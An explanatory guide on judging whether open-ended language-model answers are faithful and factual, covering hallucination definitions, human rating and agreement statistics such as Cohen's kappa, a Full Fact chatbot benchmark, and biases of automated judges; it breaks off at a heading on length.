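# Evaluating whether open-ended answers from language models are faithful and factual

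## What has to be judged in an open-ended answer

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Some prompts have one correct reply, such as a request for the capital of Portugal. Others ask for an explanation, a biography or a list of books worth reading. Replies to these prompts are called open-ended answers, because many replies with different wording and content would be acceptable. Companies that build models, and people who choose between them, want to know how often these answers go wrong, so they need a judge to read and assess them. The judge may be a person (a human rater) or a second language model with marking instructions (an automated judge).

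### Why a key does not work

When a question has only one correct reply, an evaluator can compare each answer with it. Suppose instead that a prompt asks for five novels set in Lisbon and published since 2000, with one sentence on each. An evaluator could write a reference answer with five suitable novels. A second answer might name five other suitable novels and share hardly a word with the reference. A third might copy the reference but change "Lisbon" to "Porto" in one sentence, which would make it wrong but almost identical. Medical answers are also hard to judge by comparison with a reference. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that correct replies can differ in wording, detail, order and terminology. A single reply can also mix correct and incorrect statements.

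Researchers have long used formulas that score an answer by its resemblance to a reference text. ROUGE-L counts words that the two texts share in the same order. BERTScore compares numerical representations of their words, so synonyms earn some credit. *MinosEval* (2025) argues that such formulas work well for questions with clear answers but poorly for open-ended ones. Their scores are also hard to interpret. On the open-ended Reddit questions in *RECOM* (2026), BERTScore has a floor of about 84 per cent, so a score of 85 per cent is weak evidence that an answer resembles the reference.

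Resemblance to the answer key is a poor measure of correctness even for questions that have a short key. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person mark 900 answers, given by three small models to 300 general-knowledge questions, as factually correct or not. A second person marked 300 of the answers and agreed with the first at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. ROUGE-L, with its pass mark tuned on other answers from the same model, agreed with the first person's marks at a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.47.

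### Four questions to ask instead

Without a key, the judge needs a set of separate questions, because an answer can be right in one respect and wrong in another.

Instruction following is the extent to which an answer does what was requested in the prompt. The Lisbon prompt contains several requests: the answer should have five items, each item should be a novel, set in Lisbon, and from 2000 or later, and each should get one sentence.

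*Does it keep to the supplied text?* This prompt supplies no source text, but often a user pastes in a document or a search tool fetches one. An answer is grounded if its claims are supported by a supplied or cited text. Faithfulness is the agreement of an answer with what the model received, and it consists of instruction following and grounding.

Factuality is the agreement of an answer's claims with the world. A claim is a short statement from the answer that a judge can check separately, such as "Novel A came out in 2009". Judges can't compare claims with the world directly, so they check them against chosen evidence, such as an encyclopedia or a web search, and label them "supported" or "unsupported". An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, a claim about the plot of a little-known novel may be correct even if the judge can find no review that describes the plot.

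*Do the things it names exist?* An invented item is a book, paper, product, place or software package that an answer names but that does not exist. This is a factuality error, since naming a novel implies that it exists. It deserves a separate question because it causes a different harm (a reader may search for a book that does not exist) and needs a different check, which is to look the item up in a catalogue of real ones. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates fabricated entities from fabricated statements about real ones in its list of error types.

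Five entries that a model might offer in reply to the Lisbon prompt show how the verdicts come apart. The titles are placeholders.

| Entry in the answer | The facts | Follows the instruction? | Claims true? | Item exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel A: "A ferry pilot in Lisbon looks for his brother (2009)." | All correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Novel B: "A family runs a bakery in Porto (2011)." | All correct | No | Yes | Yes |
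| Novel C: "A Lisbon locksmith inherits a house (2006)." | The hero is a tailor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Novel D: "A tram driver in Lisbon falls in love (2015)." | The story takes place in Madrid | No | No | Yes |
| Novel E: "Two sisters open a theatre in Lisbon (2018)." | No such book | Yes, going by the description | Nothing to check them against | No |

Novel B is easy to catch, since anyone who reads the sentence can see that the book does not fit. Novel D is harder because the sentence appears to follow the instruction, and a judge who reads only the prompt and the answer will pass it. Whether it does follow the instruction depends on a fact about the book, so one mistake is both a factual error and a failure to follow the instruction, and evaluators disagree about how to classify it. Xu and colleagues describe a model that was asked to list three pre-trained language models and included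 TF-IDF, which exists but is a formula for weighting words. They classify this as a factual error, but another evaluator could just as reasonably say that the answer failed to supply what the prompt requested.

Novel E is invented, yet it fits the request better than most real books would, which makes invented items hard to catch. It arguably fails the instruction too, because anyone who asks for recommendations wants books they can read. Judging existence separately lets evaluators avoid that argument and keeps them from counting one fault twice.

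Suppose a user pastes a bookshop's stock list into the prompt and asks for choices from that list only. The list wrongly gives 2002 as the publication year of Novel F, which came out in 1997. An answer that repeats 2002 is grounded in the list but false, while one that gives 1997 is true but contradicts the list. Whether to reward or penalize the second answer depends on what the user wanted from the list, and no general rule about accuracy can settle that.

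### One word, several meanings

Most published work on these questions uses the term "hallucination", whose meaning has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term was also used for false statements.

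All of these meanings remain in use, so researchers can judge the same answer in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues imagine telling a model that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asking it where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarisation may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while a researcher on general question answering may consider it correct.

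Researchers also use "faithfulness" inconsistently. Xu and colleagues use it to cover whether an answer follows instructions, agrees with the supplied text and avoids contradicting itself, while Valjakka and colleagues use it to mean that the answer key supports the answer. Other researchers call an explanation "faithful" when it matches the reasoning the model used to reach its answer, which is a different question from the four above.

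*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 64 human evaluations, finds that definitions of hallucination differ in what the judge compares the answer with, whether an unverifiable statement counts as an error, and how finely they sort errors.

A judge can compare an answer with the world or with the text the model was trained on or given. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the first comparison, describing hallucinations as plausible but false statements. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject that usage. They define a hallucination as an output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in its prompt, and they treat factuality separately. For example, if a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, it may answer "Tokyo". That is false, because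 Paris has since held the Games, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. If a model is instead given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is correct about the real Games but is a hallucination by their definition, because it contradicts the document. Bang and colleagues also ask about a bookshop in Hong Kong that does not exist, and a confident description of it is a hallucination under either definition.

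They draw the distinction because the two faults need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less, but it will know no more than before. However, training data is an awkward standard for judging answers, because outsiders can rarely inspect it. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) criticise this choice in *HALLUHARD*, although they too define hallucination as a lack of grounding. Learning that a mistake was already in the training data also doesn't help a reader who is looking for a Lisbon novel.

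The rule for comparing an answer with its reference can greatly change the result, as Valjakka and colleagues show with their 900 answers. Their reference answers are short, and models tend to add detail. If the reference must support everything in the answer, a correct reply with one true extra fact fails. The same reply passes under a more lenient rule, where an answer fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. The researchers prompted automated judges with each rule in turn and compared the verdicts with human marks for factual correctness. The human rater had passed 147 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, one of the three models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 as hallucinations under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule it flagged 40, but it now also missed 17 answers that the human rater had failed.

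Using a stronger model does not remove the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 28 of the same answers under the strict prompt and 24 under the lenient one, so two leading models applied the same strict wording very differently. Removing the additional material from answers lowered the false-alarm rate under the strict rule from 52.9 to 23.2 per cent, which suggests that these true additions were the main cause.

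Evaluations differ on whether an unverifiable statement is an error. The guidelines for human raters of image descriptions in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) generally treat it as one. "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture could show any tropical beach, while "this is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in view. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes further and counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. Liu and colleagues classify claims as true, false or unknown, and consider an answer a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. The human raters for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) also considered tone, marking a wrong answer as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination if it expressed hesitation or admitted not knowing.

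For the obscure books on the Lisbon list, a strict judge fails the sentence about a novel that no reviewer ever described, while a lenient one passes it, so strict judging will reject some true sentences and lenient judging will accept some invented ones. An evaluator who records "unsupported" separately from "false" can at least show how many such cases there were.

Evaluation schemes differ in how finely they sort errors. Many give one verdict, hallucinated or not. Xu and colleagues use eleven types of hallucination, two of which are failures to follow the instruction: doing a different task from the one in the prompt, and missing a requirement such as length or format. Liu and colleagues don't count instruction-following errors as hallucinations, so listing four novels when the prompt asked for five would be a hallucination only under Xu and colleagues' scheme. Fine sorting helps developers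 see what to repair, but it loses some accuracy. On their own test set, the main detection model of Xu and colleagues correctly separated faulty from sound answers 89 per cent of the time and picked the right type 83 per cent of the time. A version they trained only to answer yes or no did better on several other test sets.

Published error rates with the same name can also have different denominators. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both the share of all claims that contain a factual error and the share of responses that contain at least one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, defines "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate is a fair measure of how a model behaves when it does not know the answer, but a poor guide to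 how many false statements a user will see. A model that gets 80 questions in 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent. A model that gets 5 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 90 has a rate of about 5 per cent. The same effect appears in the real rankings, where LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate at 8 per cent, while Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the most correct answers, is not among the three lowest.

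Liu and colleagues accept that evaluators will keep using the word "hallucination", but ask them to state what counts as the truth for the task, what part of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. For the Lisbon prompt, the truth might be a national library's catalogue on a given date plus published reviews; the model was given no documents; and the catalogue takes precedence over a publisher's blurb. They concede that open questions have no complete record of the truth and that choosing between conflicting sources can be subjective. Even so, a second evaluator can use these three statements to repeat the test or dispute it, which isn't possible with a "hallucination rate" alone.

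### The order of the work

The evaluator starts with the prompt, because a vague one makes every later verdict arguable. For example, if a prompt asks for novels set in Lisbon, raters may disagree about whether to count one that takes place half in Angola. Human raters then label a sample of answers, and their disagreements show where the criteria are still unclear. The evaluator uses those labels to build an automated judge for the thousands of answers that people have no time to read. The judge uses different evidence for each of the four questions: it checks instructions against the prompt, grounding against the supplied document, claims against outside sources, and named items against a catalogue. A scoring rule then turns the verdicts into a number. Finally, the evaluator validates the judge by comparing it with human raters on answers not used to build it, and corrects the score for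 the mistakes this reveals.

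## Rating answers by hand and measuring agreement

To label a sample of answers by hand, an evaluator has to decide who the raters will be, what they will mark, which labels they can use and what they may look up. These decisions can change the measured error rate even when the answers stay the same, and they affect how often two careful raters agree.

### What the raters mark

The quickest method is to give each answer a single verdict. This suits qualities of the answer as a whole, such as whether it is balanced or lists as many novels as the prompt requested. It is a crude way to measure factuality, because a biography with one wrong date gets the same "contains an error" verdict as one with ten.

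Rating each sentence separately shows only roughly where an answer is wrong, because one sentence can contain several claims. "Novel C, from 2006, follows a Lisbon locksmith" gives a date, a place and an occupation. A rater who knows that the hero is a tailor has to fail the whole sentence, even if the date and place are correct.

If raters judge each claim separately, the evaluator can count how many are wrong. But someone first has to split the answer into claims, and people split text differently. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), three raters labelled the same 100 sentences and sometimes disagreed about how many claims a sentence contained. That made it hard to match one rater's labels with another's, so the researchers also measured agreement on 56 sentences with a single claim each. Fixing the list of claims before rating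 avoids this problem, but the agreement figure then leaves out any disagreement about how to split the answer.

Raters can also highlight the exact words at fault, called a span, so that a developer can see what went wrong. However, one rater may highlight "2009" and another "came out in 2009" for the same mistake, so the evaluator needs a rule for partial overlaps. Raters also have nothing to highlight when the fault is an omission. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), raters labeled every claim and marked a span only where the evidence refuted the claim, which kept the counting simple and still located the errors.

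The simplest scale has two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", which are easy to explain and convert directly into a rate. A third label, "not enough information", separates claims for which the rater found no evidence from those that a source contradicts. Further categories can record the type of error, but raters then disagree more. In the parliamentary study, each claim received a tag with many features, and a difference in one feature counted as disagreement about the claim.

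A graded scale, say from 1 to 5, lets raters penalize a date that is one year off less than an invented career. But one rater's 3 may be another's 4 unless the guidelines give an example of each grade. In a pairwise comparison, raters choose the more accurate of two answers. This is enough to choose between two models, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the better answer may still be mostly false. In their survey of human evaluations, Schmidtová and colleagues counted 28 that used categories, 14 with graded scales, 12 with marked spans and 5 with pairwise comparisons.

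### Who rates, and with what evidence

Students and crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) are easier to recruit than specialists, and they can check whether a novel appears in a library catalogue. Medical claims usually need someone with medical training, and checking them is slow. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), expert raters needed about six minutes per fact because each check required reading a long text. At that speed, two experts rating the same 1,000 facts would spend a total of 200 hours.

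Raters may need to know the specific subject of a question, not just the general field. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares "near-experts", who did not necessarily know the question's subject, with people who did. For each group, the researchers took the ten questions where the human and automated scores differed most. They then asked the raters to keep their own judgement, switch to the model's, or call the matter subjective. Both groups kept their own judgement about equally often. When they didn't, the near-experts were more likely to switch, and the deeper experts were more likely to call the matter subjective. Twenty questions is a small sample, but the result is a reason to hide an automated judge's verdicts until the raters have finished, because raters who adopt those verdicts no longer provide an independent check on the judge.

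Raters who judge grounding should ignore anything they know beyond the supplied text. For factuality, the evaluator can give all raters the same passages or let each rater search. Shared passages produce more agreement because raters can differ only in how they read them. Searching is closer to what a careful reader would do, but two raters may find different sources and reasonably reach different verdicts.

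The raters in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* inspected candidate sources and recorded the web address and passage behind each verdict so that others could see the evidence for it. The work cost about 7.50 US dollars per claim. Two more people later relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94 per cent of them. They were given the passage used for the original verdict, so the figure only measures agreement on how to interpret the evidence. Raters who had to find their own evidence would probably agree less often.

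### From pilot to final labels

Before the main work, a few raters should label a small batch so that the evaluator can read every disagreement and fix the guidelines. The two experts in the health study discussed their disagreements after the first round and refined the guidelines. Their raw agreement then rose from 64 to 78 per cent, and kappa also rose. The evaluator should use fresh items in the second round, because raters who see the same ones again may remember what they settled on.

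In training, raters practice on examples that come with explanations. *MARCH* (2025) tests how models handle ambiguous questions. For this test, five graduate-level raters received guidelines and example cases, and discussed the ambiguous ones in calibration sessions.

Two people then label the same items without seeing each other's labels. Labelling every item twice catches more mistakes but doubles the work, so many evaluators double-label only a subset. This is enough to estimate agreement if the subset contains enough unsupported claims. If 5 per cent of claims are unsupported, a subset of 100 will include about five, too few to show whether the raters recognise them.

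The evaluator also needs a rule for settling disagreements between raters. A majority vote among three raters takes little effort and corrects mistakes that only one rater makes. Discussion can bring out a fact that one rater missed, but a confident rater may persuade the others of a wrong answer. The health researchers had a third doctor decide, independently of the first two. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* used a rule based on evidence: "supported" or "refuted" overrode "not enough information", because a rater who chose either had found a relevant passage. This rule and the rest of the automatic procedure settled 98 per cent of the factuality labels, and two further people discussed the remainder. The rule is sensible when one rater searched better than the others, but it also lets a single rater who misreads a passage decide the label if the others found nothing.

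Whatever rule the evaluator uses to settle disagreements, they should calculate agreement from the labels raters gave before any discussion. Agreement calculated afterwards would not measure how clear the task was, because the raters have already settled their differences.

### A worked design: Full Fact's chatbot benchmark

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark that the British fact-checking charity began in 2026. The charity's fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. For this first phase, they hand-labelled several chatbots' repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple factual queries to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They also wrote benchmark answers and published them with the questions.

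A benchmark answer can help a human rater by listing the facts and caveats that a good reply needs. The rater can accept any wording that conveys them. The benchmark answer has to be kept up to date, because a reply that was right may be wrong weeks later if a policy has changed.

The team scored the replies on five criteria:

- Factuality covers whether the claims are verifiable and accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
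- Transparency covers good sources, admitted uncertainty and a clear line between fact and opinion.
- Timeliness covers whether the information is current and whether the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency covers whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the wording of the question changes.
- Civic responsibility covers balance on democratically important questions and the avoidance of misinformation.

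A rater can judge factuality from one reply but needs several replies to the same question to judge consistency, which is why the daily repetition matters. Civic responsibility leaves the most room for personal judgement, since people who know all the facts may still disagree about what is balanced. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity Full Fact promises to apply the same editorial standards that it uses for claims by public figures.

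The chatbots gave reliable, accurate answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. But some replies presented old information as current, and attribution to sources was uneven. In a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, including one where it stopped giving a coherent answer. Several models also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Raters who check one claim at a time can easily miss this, because every sentence may be true of England. Comparing the reply with a benchmark answer that lists the necessary caveats makes the omission visible.

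An earlier trial by Full Fact had a different design and produced less favourable results. From February 2026, reporters about to publish a fact check wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, then asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models, for example, accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Some models corrected themselves once the fact check was online, often citing it, while others repeated the mistake.

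The 39 errors don't give an error rate, because Full Fact did not state how many replies it checked. The questions were also unusually hard, since each concerned a claim that was already misleading people. OpenAI and Google objected that the charity reached the models through a channel for software developers rather than the apps most people use. Google added that the models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. By then chatbots could find the fact checks online, so the retest could not show how the website would have replied before they were published. Google's objection to the choice of models still stands, because careful labelling of the replies can't resolve it.

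### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the raters are careless. If nearly all claims are true, two raters who mark almost everything as true without reading it will agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The evaluator first works out how often the raters would agree if each kept their own overall proportion of labels but assigned them without regard to the claims. Then:

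kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator of kappa is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The following two batches of 100 claims have the same raw agreement but very different kappas.

| | Batch with few errors | Batch with many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters chose "supported" | 85 | 45 |
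| Both raters chose "unsupported" | 5 | 45 |
| Only rater 1 chose "unsupported" | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater 2 chose "unsupported" | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the batch with few errors, each rater chose "supported" for 90 claims and "unsupported" for 10. By chance, they would both choose "supported" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of claims and "unsupported" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, for a chance agreement of 82 per cent. Their actual agreement of 90 per cent is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives 8/18 = 0.44. In the other batch, each rater split the claims equally between the two labels, so chance agreement is 25 + 25 = 50 per cent. Their actual agreement, again 90 per cent, is 40 points above chance out of a possible 50, which gives 0.80.

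Rare errors therefore lower kappa because they raise the agreement expected by chance, so the same ten disagreements take away a larger share of the possible agreement beyond chance. The low kappa also reflects real disagreement about which claims are wrong. In the first batch, both raters flagged only 5 of the 15 claims that at least one of them flagged. In the second, both flagged 45 of 55. An evaluator who is looking for errors should worry about the first pair of raters, even though they agreed on 90 per cent of claims.

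Kappa is uninformative when errors are extremely rare. On one question about the quality of its long answers, *MARCH* reports average agreement of 98.9 per cent but a kappa of −0.006, slightly worse than chance. (This is Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but allows more than two raters.) If three people had each rated 60 items, a single dissenting label would produce exactly these figures. They don't show whether the raters would recognise a bad answer, since the raters saw almost none. To find out, the evaluator would have to add items that are likely to be faulty.

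The health researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls much less when errors are rare. It gives 0.88 for the batch with few errors and 0.80 for the other, which reverses their order. A researcher could make a study look better by choosing whichever statistic is higher. Publishing the four counts from the table prevents this, because readers can then calculate either one.

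Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and allows missing labels, for example when five people share the work and only two or three of them label each claim. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and its values are interpreted like kappa's. On a graded scale, alpha can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 3 and 4.

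In practice, agreement on claim checking is often modest, even among experts. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts who verified claims reached an alpha of 0.39 on the test set, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.51. Such intervals matter because a few claims can change the result substantially. In the batch with few errors, if both raters had flagged two of the ten disputed claims, one that only the first rater flagged and one that only the second did, their kappa would have been 0.59 instead of 0.44.

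For *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), three raters labelled 1,687 items, each pairing a short statement with a model's answer. Their pairwise kappas were 0.60 to 0.63. The researchers used the majority vote as the final label, and individual raters agreed with it at about 0.80. They present this as evidence that the final labels are consistent with each rater's judgement, but each rater's own vote helped decide the majority, which raises the figure. The pairwise kappas are a better guide to how far a new rater would agree with any of the three.

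High agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings are correct, because two raters who rely on the same mistaken web page will agree about the claims it covers.

### Slips and unclear criteria

Two raters may disagree because one was careless or because the guidelines allow two readings. Kappa doesn't distinguish between these causes, but you can often tell them apart by looking at the labels, especially if the raters label some items again after a week without seeing their first labels.

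| Claim, and what the sources show | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 1, a week later | Rater 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel G came out in 2009. (Every catalogue has 2009.) | Supported | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| Novel H is set in Lisbon. (Half of it takes place in Angola.) | Supported | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Novel J was a great success. (It sold well, but only in Portugal.) | Supported | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

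Rater 2 made a mistake on Novel G, perhaps by misreading a date, and corrected it without help. On the other two claims, both raters kept their verdicts because the guidelines did not define "set in" or "success". Careless errors tend to occur across all sorts of claims, and may become more frequent late in a session or come mostly from one person. Disagreements over a criterion cluster around particular words or types of claim, and each rater can give a reason for their verdict.

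Disagreements also tend to be lopsided, with one rater flagging most of the disputed claims. If rater 2 had flagged nine of the ten disputed claims in the batch with few errors, and rater 1 only one, kappa would be 0.45, almost the same as before. That split suggests that rater 2 applies a stricter standard throughout, which kappa alone would not show.

Disagreements are easier to diagnose when raters write down their reasons. *NewsBench* recorded experts' reasoning as well as their labels, and traced some disagreements to the wording of a claim. One claim said that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts who have read the same government statements may reasonably differ on whether they show that "most states" say this. Senior experts settled the final labels and gave further guidance on ambiguous claims.

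The two causes need different remedies. Shorter sessions, more practice and a third vote all reduce slips. A third vote does little for an unclear criterion, because the result then depends on which reading the third person prefers. The evaluator should instead rewrite the criterion, for instance by requiring that at least half of a novel takes place in Lisbon, and have the affected items labelled again. Sometimes no rule would be fair, as with "a great success". Keeping both labels is then more honest, and an automated judge can still be validated when several labels are defensible.

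### What published evaluations leave out

Published evaluations often leave out details that readers need to judge their labels. Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 27 gave no agreement figure. Only 22 described any quality checks, such as a pilot or training, and only five used more than one kind. Guidelines were available for 46, but only six included examples, which are the easiest way to show raters where the boundary between labels lies. Twelve papers did not identify the raters.

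Only seven evaluations compared answers with outside knowledge, and for another 11 the survey team could not tell what the raters had compared them with. Nearly half of the evaluations concerned summaries, for which the source document is the natural standard. Published work on human rating is therefore mostly about grounding, and it offers less guidance on checking whether a biography or a list of novels is factually correct.

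Among the evaluations that reported agreement, the survey team classed 20 as high, 15 as medium and only two as low. They suspect that researchers tend to leave out low figures because peer reviewers may judge a paper more harshly for them. Schmidtová and colleagues ask reviewers not to reject such work if the study had proper checks on its raters, since low agreement may come from a subjective task or ambiguous items. Reporting rules have helped only partly. Of 47 papers at venues with a checklist that asks for the full instructions to raters, 14 provided no guidelines.

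The number of hallucination papers that mention human evaluation has grown every year, but their share of all hallucination papers has fallen below half. Over the same period, researchers turned to automated judges. The survey team found them in one hallucination paper from 2023 and in 40 from 2024.

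## Building an automated judge and knowing its usual errors

An automated judge is a language model that grades an answer against marking criteria, given the original prompt and sometimes a reference answer or evidence. Its mistakes tend to follow patterns, and an evaluator can test for most of them before relying on its scores.

The method spread after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* in 2023. Human experts chose between pairs of answers to a set of questions called MT-Bench, and the study found that model judges often made the same choices as people. It also described biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers, and the judge's own answers. Researchers have since measured all three biases in newer models.

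Agreement with people on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a judge can spot factual errors, because the labels record which answer experts preferred. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. The judges' agreement with the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Evaluators should therefore choose a factuality judge by its results on answers known to be right or wrong.

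### Four formats

| Format | What the judge returns | When it is fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | A grade for the whole answer, such as 1 to 5 | Watching for large changes in overall quality | The grade does not show what went wrong |
| Pairwise choice | The better of two answers | Choosing between two models | It gives no error rate and is open to order effects |
| Comparison with a reference | Whether the answer agrees with a reference answer | Questions with a settled answer that people can word in many ways | The judge may fail an answer for a true addition |
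| Rubric, item by item | A verdict on each criterion | Long answers that must meet several requirements | Someone has to write and check the criteria |

The judging format can change the conclusion. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected questions sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency and the agency's official replies, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge other models' answers in two ways. When GPT-4o compared answers with a reference, one small model, Exaone3.5-7.8B, passed on 14 per cent of questions without any documents and 47 per cent with the relevant regulations. In the pairwise format, GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the official reply 15 per cent of the time without the regulations and 14 per cent with them. The pairwise result does not show the gain in accuracy, perhaps because an answer can become correct and still be worse than an expert's.

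Rubrics work best when each question has its own. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists of one to five items for 653 questions about photographs. One user wanted to identify a worm-like creature they had photographed in the sea off Jeju Island. To meet the checklist for this question, an answer must give the correct species name and make clear that the animal is a snail. The judge marks each item as met, partly met or not met, and quotes a line from the answer to justify its mark. Choi and colleagues traced most of its doubtful verdicts to leniency or superficial keyword matching. For instance, a judge that matches keywords could credit an answer that says "this is not a snail" because it contains the word "snail".

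### A prompt for one criterion

The human raters' guidelines are a good starting point for the judge's prompt, because they already contain the rules that settled earlier disagreements. One such rule was that at least half of a novel must take place in Lisbon. A judge prompt for that criterion might read:

> Check one entry in a list of recommended novels against one criterion.
>
> Criterion: at least half of the novel takes place in Lisbon.
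>
> Entry: [title and description from the answer]
>
> Evidence: [plot summary from a published review]
>
> Use only the evidence. The entry's own description is not evidence. Ignore its length, style and tone.
>
> Example: a novel that leaves Lisbon for Angola after two of its twelve chapters does not meet the criterion.
>
> First copy the passage that decides the answer. Then write YES or NO. If the evidence does not show where the novel takes place, write UNCLEAR.

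The copied passage lets a person check the verdict quickly, and the example shows where the boundary is. The judge can answer UNCLEAR instead of guessing, and the evaluator can count those cases separately.

A good judge prompt also tests a single criterion. Chae and colleagues had their judge return a 1 if an answer was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply, and a 0 otherwise, so a 0 could mean that the answer was false or just incomplete. Separate prompts for correctness and comprehensiveness would have distinguished the two cases.

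### The order of two answers

In a pairwise comparison, the judge may favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. To test for this, the evaluator runs each pair twice, swapping their order the second time. If the judge picks the first position both times, it has chosen a different answer each time, so at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran this test with four judges on summaries of 200 newspaper articles. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the summaries reversed the result for 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found reversals in 55 per cent of pairs across four older judges, and in 79 per cent for Gemma 2. Random guessing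 would reverse about half of the pairs, so judges with higher rates must have been influenced by the order.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they detect little difference between two answers. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them.

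Some recent models show very little bias towards the first or second answer on average. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. On MT-Bench the difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a small average bias can still reverse its verdicts when the answers swap places, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Among the 16 judges for which they counted reversals, the median rate was 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on the harder JudgeBench.

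The bias also varies by task, so an evaluator can't rely on a published figure for the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But on a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected its verdict on 908 pairs, and it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them. The direction of the bias can change too. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but leaned heavily towards the second in *BayesJudge*.

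Zarei and colleagues reduced the problem by letting judges declare a tie and having them consider the summaries criterion by criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. Another remedy is to run both orders and record a tie whenever the winners differ. This stops either position from gaining an advantage, but as Awuni and colleagues point out, it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. A judge that marks one answer at a time avoids the problem.

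### Length

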